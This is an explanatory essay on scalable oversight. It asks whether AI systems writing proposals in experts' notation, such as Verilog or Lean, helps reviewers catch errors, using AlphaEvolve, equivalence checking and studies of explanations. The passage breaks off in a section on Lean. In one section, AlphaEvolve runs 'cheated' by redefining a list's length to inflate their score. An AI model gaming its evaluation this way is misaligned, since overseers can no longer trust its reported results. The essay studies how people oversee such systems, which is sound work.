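# Having AI Write Its Proposals in the Notation Experts Already Use: Does It Help Them Check the Work?

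## What the proposal claims and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft circuit designs, mathematical proofs, computer programs and contract clauses, and in most settings a person still decides whether to accept, change or reject the result. A *proposal* is a piece of work awaiting that decision. Deciding on proposals is one form of human oversight, and it gets harder as AI systems work faster than their reviewers and come to know more than they do. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition, "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us", and reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model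 to determine which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records. To grade the model's answers, a person has to read the same records or find an easier way to tell good answers from bad ones.

Some developers and researchers hold that experts can oversee an AI system more easily and reliably when it writes its proposals in their field's *native formalism*, the notation they use to write and exchange their own work. Every technical field has one. Hardware engineers use Verilog, programmers use source code, and lawyers use the conventions of legal drafting. The AI system could instead supply a *natural-language explanation*, prose that describes or justifies the proposal but that nobody will put to use.

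### The claim and its three properties

The strongest version of the claim rests on four reasons. Experts read their own notation fluently and have years of practice at spotting what looks wrong in it. The notation is more precise than prose. Software can often check it. Experts can also use it to examine the work itself, as engineers could when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit change in Verilog. This last reason is probably the best of the four. If a summary describes only the removal of redundant bits, but the Verilog also removes a bit the circuit needs, someone who reads only the summary will approve a different circuit from the one that would be built.

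These reasons draw on three properties that people often confuse. A notation can be familiar to the expert, precise in meaning, and checkable by machine. Legal drafting is familiar to lawyers, but the meaning of a phrase like "reasonable efforts" depends on courts and circumstances, and no program can certify that a clause will do what the client wants. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people write statements and proofs as code and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. It is precise and checkable whoever uses it, but familiar only to the mathematicians who have learned it. Other mathematicians work in the usual journal mixture of sentences and symbols, so for them a Lean file is closer to a foreign language than to a native formalism. Ordinary source code is familiar to programmers and exact about what the computer will do, but a machine can check it only against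 some statement of what it ought to do.

Familiar notation can help only a person who reads the proposal, while a machine check works just as well if nobody reads it. If an AI-written circuit turns out to be correct after an engineer has read it and a verification tool has passed it, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the engineer's reading or the tool's check was responsible.

### From intention to checker

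A proposal starts with something a person wants. A person or an AI system writes a *specification*, which states what the proposal must achieve. The AI system then produces the proposal, and a checker compares it with the specification. For a proof, the checker is the kernel. For a circuit, it may be an *equivalence checker*, software that proves that two circuits give the same outputs for all permitted inputs.

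A natural specification for a program that sorts a list of customers by name is that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that discards the input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same customers as the input, but no checker could detect that omission, because a checker only tests the program against the specification it is given. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the same distinction for proofs. However many false proofs an AI model produces, the kernel will reject them and only time is lost, but the kernel will not catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions it uses.

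*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the gap between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. This gap has two parts. Software can close the part between the specification and the program, but the part between the user's wish and the specification needs a person. From here on, "intent gap" refers only to the second part. *Intent Formalization* proposes that AI automatically translate informal wishes into formal specifications. This gives the checker a specification to work with, but a person also has to judge that new document.

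*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof depends on a model, on assumptions and on a match between the formal text and the system that runs. A circuit can be provably equivalent to its predecessor in a model that leaves out heat and timing. So a person has to judge whether the specification captures the intention and whether the model resembles the world. The machine can do nearly all the rest, provided its kernel is sound.

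### The case for formal methods as oversight

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a blog post from Stanford, bases an argument for oversight on this division of labour. Colleagues worry that models generate text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim, trust and move on. Miranda replies that they are treating checking as a single activity, "one human eye against an avalanche of generated text". The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long and intricate for most people to audit, but its statement is short. If somebody writes the theorem in Lean, the kernel checks the proof and the person only has to verify that the Lean statement means what the informal theorem means. Comparing a translation with its original takes much less effort than following the argument.

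Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that a reviewer still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Reviewers may still read these too shallowly, but they have less to read, though how much less varies a great deal. Fermat's Last Theorem is about as favourable an example as mathematics offers, since a schoolchild can follow the statement. A theorem about objects that take pages to define leaves more to read, and the specification of a working program can be long and dull. The argument depends on how often people catch a bad formal statement, which the post does not measure.

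*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that if AI writes the formal proofs, someone must verify them, and if the proofs are too long for people to inspect, people have to trust the system they are evaluating. This seems mistaken about the proof itself, because the kernel can check a proof no matter who wrote it, and a longer proof only takes more computing time. The paper is more convincing when it lists a wrong specification among the limits of formal verification.

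*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow that tries to address this problem. A person makes a request in English, and the AI agent interviews them about what they want. The agent then returns an implementation, a specification, a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification, a set of tests, and "certificates" that restate the specification in simplified vocabulary. The paper says the certificates are included because formal statements are hard to read. This counts against the claim that formal notation helps experts read, since the formal text here is for the machine to check and the human reviewer is given a simpler version.

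### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Arguments like Miranda's tend to assume that the person does the remaining job properly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. Their starting point is the interactive proof, a construction from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. In the classical theory the verifier never slips. In their version the prover is a large language model (LLM), the verifier is a person, and two error rates describe each check:

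- *q* is the highest probability that the check, correctly carried out, passes a false claim.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.

The person catches a false claim if the check would expose the fault and they do it properly, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). So the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), which is 0.28 if *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.9. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every botched check ends in a pass.

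Repeating the check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but weakens the guarantee that a true one will be accepted. If the bounds hold in every round regardless of what happened earlier, they multiply, so three checks in a row let a false claim through at most 2.2% of the time. But a true claim must also pass all three, so even if the AI always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting it falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

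The value of a small check depends heavily on how faults are distributed through the proposal. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must satisfy *J* separate requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A faulty schedule may violate only one requirement, in which case checking one at random misses the fault with probability *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. With 200 requirements and a flawless reviewer, it would take 598 random checks to push the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5%, while checking every requirement once would take 200.

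Matrix multiplication is an easier case, because a randomised test due to Freivalds detects any wrong product with probability at least one half. The paper compares five such tests with one direct multiplication, for the same total human effort. Direct multiplication is exact (*q* = 0), but the assumed reviewer gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong products pass. With the five easy tests, at most 3.3% pass. This result depends on assumed values for mental load. Halving the load of the direct multiplication lowers its figure to 3.4%, within the paper's 5% target. No people took part, so *c* is still unknown for a lawyer with a clause or an engineer with a circuit.

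The model still helps clarify the dispute about notation. An incomplete prose description raises *q*, because even a careful reader can miss a fault that the description leaves out. An unfamiliar formal text lowers *c*, because the reader fails to see a fault that is on the page. A machine check brings both errors close to zero for the link it covers, but it doesn't reduce either error when someone reads the specification.

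### What experiments with explanations found

Prose is the natural comparison for expert notation because chatbots write prose by default, anyone can read it, and reviewers fall back on it when the notation is too hard. Researchers have also spent years testing whether explanations help people judge AI output. Most of that work concerns *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

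The early results were discouraging, and Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a reason. They argued that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must trust the answer or solve the maze, but a person shown the path can check it by following it. If the path crosses a wall, however, that does not prove that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification, then checked whether a person and AI together did better than either alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed this gain. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three the gain may have been unrelated to the explanations. Because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, on studies whose outcomes were already published,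 the pattern is only suggestive.

Fok and Weld's account gives the native-formalism claim some support. They cite older psychology research on when one member of a group can demonstrate a right answer to the others. One condition is that the group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, and another is that members who could not find the solution know enough to recognise it. Experts reading their own notation plausibly meet both. Fok and Weld also argue that whether an explanation faithfully reports the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision; a proof, for example, is valid even if it was found by lucky guesswork.

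Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested 731 people on mazes across five studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its suggested path ran through a wall. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. This fits the authors' view that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

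Their second study bears on notation. Some participants saw the path drawn on the maze, while others got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Those given the written path were about as prone to accept wrong answers as people given no explanation. The drawn path helped because people could see it on the maze itself, with the walls in view. The written path was precise enough for a ten-line program to check, but that precision alone didn't help readers.

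More recent trials used language models and harder questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers, half of which were wrong. There were 25 people in each condition. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. They accepted 58.0% when an explanation argued that the answer was correct, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against. Each percentage rests on roughly 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. The one-sided explanation mostly made people more willing to accept answers in general, and its effect was much clearer on correct answers, where acceptance rose from 60.4% to 74.0%. The paper's introduction says such explanations increase "false trust", the share of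 accepted answers that are wrong, but in its own results that share was lower with the one-sided explanation (43.9%) than with none (47.3%).

A smaller study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a difference in the same direction. Its 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems correctly 83.6% of the time without the model's justification and 80.9% with it. In tests with other language models as judges, errors from stronger models tended to be harder to spot from their justifications. If that holds for people, prose explanations will become less useful for oversight as the systems improve.

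More time and outside sources do not necessarily help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran one study in which 192 people questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model alone got 75% of the questions right, and people working with it got 71%. Showing them arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy overall, though it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on web research per question after seeing the AI's answer. The research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. A list of AI-written research questions did not improve accuracy (73% with the list, 74% without), and ten people who never saw any AI output scored 73%.

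There is also evidence that explanations help people catch an AI's errors. On questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when they had its explanation and from 27.5% when they had only its prediction. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because an LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. Layout matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time in an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time in ordinary running text. A test comparing badly formatted prose with well-formatted code would therefore partly measure the effect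 of formatting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still described the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

A middle position between raw notation and free prose is to write prose built from the features that experts themselves use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) lists such features for seven tasks, compiled with ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology. One feature for predicting sepsis, for example, is age over 65. A language model then splits an explanation into single claims, discards irrelevant ones, and scores each remaining claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well it matches an expert criterion. The explanation's score is the average, with discarded claims counting as zero. This measures whether an explanation resembles expert reasoning, but not whether the prediction was right. An explanation could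 cite age, temperature and blood pressure as a good clinician would and still identify the wrong patient. Testing whether such explanations help doctors catch errors would require a separate experiment.

### What a fair test would look like

Hardly any of these experiments had experts reading their own notation. The participants were students, online recruits and freelancers, mostly answering questions outside their training. Studies that asked people to check robot rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, come closer. A fair test of the full claim would show each proposal to some reviewers in the notation their field already uses, to others in prose, and to a third group in both. The reviewers would be people whose job is to accept or reject such work. The experimenters would plant two kinds of error, proposals that violate their specification and specifications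 that don't capture what was intended, because a machine check can catch only the first kind. Reviewers would work both with and without the machine check, so that its effect could be separated from the effect of the notation.

The test could easily go wrong if the experimenters write the prose explanations themselves. If they describe the proposal as it ought to be, the prose will omit the planted error and the comparison will be unfair, but if they describe the error faithfully, they may draw the reader's attention to it. It is more realistic to have an AI system write the explanation from the faulty proposal. The experimenters can then record how often the error appears in the text, to distinguish errors the prose left out from errors the reader overlooked.

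The *detection rate*, the share of faulty proposals that a reviewer rejects, means little without the number of false alarms, the sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are faulty. Reviewer A rejects 8 faulty proposals and 9 sound ones, while Reviewer B rejects 4 faulty proposals and no sound ones. For comparison, the last row shows a reviewer who accepts everything unread.

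| Reviewer | Faulty rejected (of 10) | Sound rejected (of 90) | Accepted | Faulty among accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2 (2.4%) | 89 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 96 | 6 (6.3%) | 94 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |

B scores highest on plain accuracy, and A scores lower than the person who reads nothing. But B accepts three times as many faulty proposals as A. Zhu and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this problem by giving wrong answers the same weight as right ones, however rare the wrong ones are.

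Reviewer A stops four more faulty proposals than B but also rejects nine more sound ones, so A is the better choice if accepting one faulty proposal does more harm than rejecting 2.25 sound ones. A flaw in a chip about to be manufactured easily does that much harm, but an awkward clause in a first draft may not. The comparison should also include reading time, because a notation that doubles the detection rate but takes ten times as long to read may leave most of the proposals unread. Reviewers' confidence should be recorded too, because Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew surer of wrong answers the longer they looked. A real experiment would need more than ten faulty proposals, since with only ten, one extra catch changes the detection rate by ten percentage points.

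## A circuit change that AlphaEvolve proposed in Verilog

Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reports that an AI system of the same name proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit, written in Verilog. The change went into the design of an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's processor for AI work. The company calls Verilog "the standard language of chip designers" and argues that using it helps AI and engineers collaborate. The case involved real experts, a notation they already use, and real consequences if the change was wrong. But nobody compared the Verilog with a prose version, so the case's value as evidence depends largely on who checked the change and how.

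### From Verilog to silicon

Verilog is a language for describing hardware. Its code looks like a program, but it describes parts of a circuit that all work at the same time, rather than steps for a processor to carry out in order. Engineers mostly write it at the register-transfer level (RTL), specifying which registers (small stores of bits) the circuit has and how their contents change at each tick of a clock.

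A factory can't build a chip directly from RTL. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in between. Logic synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Physical design then gives every gate a position and every connection a route. After more checks, the factory makes the chip and engineers test it. If a mistake reaches the factory, the company may have to manufacture the chip again.

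Companies therefore spend heavily on catching mistakes early. Zheng and colleagues put verification at 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. They cite a 2024 industry study in which projects averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers at their peak. Most verification work is simulation, in which software runs the described circuit on chosen or random inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Engineers also use equivalence checking to confirm that the netlist still does what the RTL does. Reading a change in Verilog is one of many ways engineers catch mistakes.

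### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind the announcement, describe a loop. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from earlier candidates and their scores.
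2. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose edits, usually as a block of existing code and the block that should replace it.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it, often with cheap tests first so that bad candidates fail early.
4. A database stores the results, and the promising ones go into later prompts.

The person defines what counts as better in an evaluation function, and the system searches for designs that score well on it. The function is therefore the specification, or at least the part of it that affects the search. If a circuit's score depended only on area and power, deleting bits that the circuit needs would improve the score. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes this danger in a related project, where AI agents rewrite the code of ABC, a synthesis program. A single wrong rewrite can silently corrupt the resulting circuit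 and produce a false improvement, so the project checks equivalence after every code change, before scoring.

### What the white paper adds

AlphaEvolve was asked to shrink an already highly optimised circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and cut its power use without changing its function. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and TPU designers validated the change. Novikov and colleagues go further than the announcement by calling the use of Verilog a key advantage, "fostering trust and simplifying adoption". They report no measurement of either effect, and greater trust could mean more overreliance.

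The white paper says the final proposal must pass "robust verification methods", but not which ones the designers used, how much they relied on reading the code, or how large the saving was. It does report, as the announcement does not, that synthesis tools later in the design process found the same improvement independently. The paper credits AlphaEvolve with improving the source code early. But if the synthesis tools would have removed the bits anyway, the finished chip may have been much the same without the proposal, and its correctness depended little on anyone's ability to read Verilog.

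### Removing two bits from an accumulator

Novikov and colleagues don't print the circuit, but a small invented example shows what a reader must do to check such a change. The example is an accumulator, a circuit that keeps a running total. At each clock tick, it multiplies two unsigned 4-bit numbers and adds the product to the total. When `start` is 1, it replaces the old total with the new product.

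```verilog
module accumulate (input clk, input start,
                   input [3:0] a, input [3:0] b,
                   output [11:0] sum);
  reg [11:0] acc;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (start) acc <= a * b;
    else       acc <= acc + a * b;
  assign sum = acc;
endmodule
```

A 4-bit number is at most 15, so each product is at most 225. Suppose the chip always adds four products and then raises `start` again. The total can't exceed 900, and 10 bits can hold anything up to 1,023, so the top two of the 12 bits in `acc` are always zero. An AI system could propose changing `reg [11:0] acc` to `reg [9:0] acc` without changing any other line.

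A year later, another team reuses the block to add eight products. The total can now reach 1,800, but the register keeps only the lowest ten bits.

| Products added, all 15 × 15 | Output with 12 bits | Output with 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 1,125 | 101 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 776 |

The circuit does not flag the error, and simulation could easily miss it. If the inputs are uniformly random, fewer than one in a thousand sums of eight products exceeds 1,023.

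A designer who reads the proposed change can see exactly which bits it removes and work out the new limit. The designer then needs to know how many products the block adds. That depends on the circuit that drives `start`, which is outside the module and may be in another file by another engineer. The summary "removes unused bits" is true when the block adds four products, but it gives readers no reason to check that number.

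The Verilog specifies what will be built but omits the assumption under which the change is safe. A better prose description could state it: "Removes two bits that stay zero as long as the block adds at most four products." Engineers could also write the assumption in SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog that includes *assertions*, statements about expected behaviour that simulators and formal tools can check. An assertion that `start` returns at least every fourth tick would flag the eight-product reuse even on inputs that don't overflow.

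A synthesis tool should remove logic only where it can show that the outputs stay the same. Given this accumulator on its own, it would have to keep all 12 bits, because nothing inside the module stops `start` from staying at 0. If the circuit instead added four products in one expression during a single tick, the tool could work out that the top two bits are always zero. Google's tools did find the TPU saving, so the circuit itself probably justified that change, without relying on an unwritten assumption about how people would use it. That would make it safer than the accumulator change and less dependent on human judgement.

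### What equivalence checking proves

Equivalence checking covers all permitted inputs, not just the sample tried in simulation. The software connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs, compares each pair of outputs, and combines the comparisons into one signal that is 1 whenever any pair differs. It then searches for inputs that make this signal 1, commonly using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true. If the solver finds such inputs, the engineer can replay them as a counterexample. If it proves there are none, the circuits are equivalent. Four pairs of 4-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once.

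Registers make the two circuits harder to compare, because the output depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. One shortcut is to pair up the registers in the two circuits and compare the logic that feeds each pair over a single tick. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* uses this shortcut, and it is sound there because the AI's changes don't affect how the circuits behave from tick to tick. The accumulator change removes two bits of storage, so some pairs no longer exist. The checker can instead lay out four copies of the logic, one per tick, and compare the totals after each. Four ticks are enough because every `start` discards the old total.

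The result depends on which inputs the engineer permits. If the engineer gives the checker no rule about `start`, it can return the counterexample in the table's second row, where five products give 1,125 in the old circuit and 101 in the new one. The engineer then has to decide whether that can happen in the chip. If they add the rule that at most four products come between starts, the proof succeeds. That rule is now part of the specification. The proof doesn't cover the second team's use, so they need to run the check again with a rule that allows eight. Still, this is better than the bare Verilog or the vague summary, because the proof fails until somebody writes the assumption down.

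Equivalence checking is unusually well suited to optimising an existing circuit because the old circuit, barring bugs, already gives the right output for every input. *CktEvo* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that improve circuits, defines the task as finding a functionally equivalent variant of a "golden" design. Its largest design has 12,285 lines in 25 modules, too many for anyone to reread after each edit. Other projects use weaker checks than proof. *POET* (2026), a system that evolves Verilog to save power, lists bit-width reduction among its standard strategies and tests each candidate with a testbench, which simulates the circuit on a set of inputs and checks the results. A testbench for the four-product accumulator would rightly pass the 10-bit version, but one for the eight-product reuse might wrongly pass it.

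### Other proposals from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. The rule tries to prevent this by scoring each machine on *c*, the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m*, the share of its free memory:

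score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each resource, and −5.25 if it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory. An engineer can see from the formula that balanced use scores higher. The published code misleadingly names the first quantity `cpu_residual`. The name suggests what is left over, but the code computes the share the job would use, so anyone who relied on the name would read the rule backwards.

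Novikov and colleagues chose this rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret, debug and predict it. The alternative would have been a neural network, so their choice shows the appeal of readable code over numerical weights, but not how code compares with a prose explanation. Establishing the benefit, an average recovery of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, required a simulator and measurements after deployment, and couldn't have been done by reading the code. Misreading the rule would also have done little harm, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

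Another result in the white paper suggests that experts don't need familiar notation to check the work. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code to speed up attention, a part of a language model, by 32%. Developers normally read such code only for debugging and don't edit it. The team compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The paper doesn't say how long this check took or what tools the experts used, so it may have been much more work than checking ordinary source code.

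By the following year AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for TPU design. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. A correct but counterintuitive circuit looks wrong even to engineers fluent in Verilog, so they could not have safely accepted this one on a first reading. They must have relied on something else, such as a proof, extensive simulation or a long analysis, but the post doesn't specify which.

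Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly didn't read them, and instead looked at how the score rose over time, at the mathematical objects the programs constructed, such as sets of points, and at pictures of those objects. AI-written summaries were vague but helped the mathematicians decide which programs to open.

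Python was not the usual notation for the participants who rarely wrote code, and a set of points is closer to what a geometer works with. Their preference for pictures over code fits the idea that experts check best in familiar terms, but it also suggests that the executable text isn't always the best thing to show them. The participants had plenty of cheating to detect. In one experiment the AI defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length, which raised the score without solving the problem. One participant said of such runs that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues drew on interviews, messages and usage logs and don't report detection rates, so we don't know how often reading the program would have exposed a cheat that the pictures missed.

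### Generating circuits together with their checks

A new circuit has no older version to serve as its specification, so somebody has to write a specification. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reference model in C, a programming language that hardware companies already use for this purpose. The system divides the C program into functions, asks a language model to write a matching Verilog module for each one, and runs an equivalence checker on each pair. If the two differ, the system returns the counterexample to the language model, which has up to 20 attempts to repair the module.

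The study tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 23 modules for floating-point arithmetic, with 20 runs per module. First attempts passed the equivalence check between 5% and 95% of the time, depending on the module. After repairs, 20 of the 23 modules passed in at least 95% of runs, and the worst, an adder spread over several clock cycles, passed in 70%. The counterexamples raised the success rate on one module from 55% to 95%. Engineers' own designs were still smaller and faster. The AI's version of one multiplier took up 37% more area and was 85% slower, and its version of another took up 21% more area and was 42% slower.

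The proof in FormalRTL shows only that the Verilog matches a C model, and Li and colleagues wrote some of those models by hand. An error in the C model would carry over into the Verilog. A reviewer might do better to read the C than the Verilog, because the C is shorter on some tasks and has less detail about clock ticks, but the experiments didn't include any reviewers.

*CktFormalizer* (2026) moves further from the engineers' notation by having language models describe circuits in Lean, a proof assistant. It reports six designs that passed simulation with 9.9% to 35.2% less area and, separately, proofs that circuits match their Lean specifications. These proofs cover a circuit's logic, not its timing. In one run that optimised for area, signals in the selected design still arrived 0.37 nanoseconds too late. A hardware engineer would have to learn Lean before reviewing the specification,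 so this approach gives up some familiarity to make machine checking easier.

Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, cite a finding that 44.2% of AI-generated designs that passed every testbench in a common benchmark failed formal verification. Their system translates an English request into a formal *contract* and then turns the contract into a circuit in small steps. A language model proposes each design decision, and a program verifier called Dafny has to prove the step correct before the system applies it. Engineers can trace every line of the final Verilog back to a decision and a requirement. The contract uses syntax close to SystemVerilog assertions, and each clause refers to the English sentence it is based on.

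The worked example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers held in registers *a* and *b*. The contract requires the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* to stay the same throughout. The model proposes replacing *a* with *a* − *b* when *a* is larger, replacing *b* with *b* − *a* when *b* is larger, and leaving both unchanged when they are equal, because their common value is then the answer. Dafny proves that the subtractions preserve the greatest common divisor.

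The contract is short and easy to read, but a circuit that does nothing would also satisfy it, since registers that never change keep their greatest common divisor. To keep the example simple, the authors left out the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, which they establish separately. A busy reviewer might not notice the omission, even in a contract of a few lines.

The system passed the benchmarks' own tests on 202 of 210 sound problems with one Gemini model and on 201 with another. When asked for Verilog in a single call, the same models passed on 198 and 200. The proofs added little to the pass rate, but they guaranteed that each design met its contract. Li, Mandell and Pan also found nine problems in which the written request contradicted the test. None of the system's designs passed in five attempts at each, which was the right result because a design could pass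 only by departing from the request. An engineer still has to confirm that the contract says what the customer wants. Although the paper's title includes "human-interpretable", the researchers did not test whether engineers understand these contracts or find mistakes in them.

### Do engineers catch more errors in Verilog?

No published measurement shows that engineers caught more errors because an AI system wrote its proposal in Verilog. Google DeepMind hasn't published one, and neither FormalRTL nor the stepwise refinement project tested human readers. Zheng and colleagues list rigorous evaluation of human effort as one of the field's open challenges. The closest evidence is about how visible the errors are and how well AI reviewers spot them.

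*EstRTL* (2026) examined the errors that four language models, including GPT-4o, made when writing circuits for 156 tasks. On average, the researchers judged 49% of the errors to be obvious and very unlikely to come from a human engineer, and the most common errors affected only one or two lines. An engineer reading the Verilog would have a decent chance of catching such mistakes, which a summary might not mention. But the researchers knew the code was wrong, which makes an error much easier to call obvious. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes, leaving reviewers with mostly subtler ones.

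In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers. Each model saw a specification and one Verilog module, without any simulation, and had to judge whether the module was correct. The benchmark has 114 correct and 114 faulty modules. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best overall, missing 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejecting 1.8% of the correct ones. Verilog evidently contains enough information for a skilled reader to find most faults in small modules. However, these readers were machines, and the study didn't test prose explanations, so it can't show that Verilog has an advantage over them.

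Some of the false alarms came from the notation. In Verilog, the width of an intermediate result can depend on the surrounding expression. In the accumulator above, `a * b` multiplies two 4-bit numbers and keeps all the bits of the product because the destination is wider. A reader who forgets this rule will conclude that the product loses its upper bits and reject a correct circuit. Mahmud found a false rejection of this general kind, along with others in which the models invented requirements the specification didn't contain. Engineers know the width rule better than newcomers do, but they still have to apply it correctly to benefit from the notation's precision.

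Mahmud's results are also relevant to designing the missing experiment with engineers. Across 42 designs, the models missed real faults from AI-written code in 28 of 504 judgements, but missed artificial faults, made by changing a single operator, in only 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an AI's own mistakes are harder to see because they sit in code generated to look right. Testing engineers on simple faults planted in good Verilog would therefore probably overestimate how well they catch an AI's mistakes.

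## The Riemann hypothesis proof released only in Lean

Google DeepMind didn't report how far its chip designers relied on reading AlphaEvolve's Verilog, but the experts who accepted the most famous mathematical result of 2026 had not read the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. It came with a four-page note, as IANS (2026) reported, but no paper explaining the argument. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

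Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are easy to find. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

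### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type, much as in ordinary programming, where 7 has the type "whole number" and a program that puts text in its place won't compile. Lean extends the idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
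  fun h =>
    ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: for any propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The last two lines are the proof. They define a function that takes `h`, a proof of "P and Q", and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of this function and compares it with the statement, so a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement. If the last line were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would reject it because the function would return a proof of "P and Q" instead of "Q and P".

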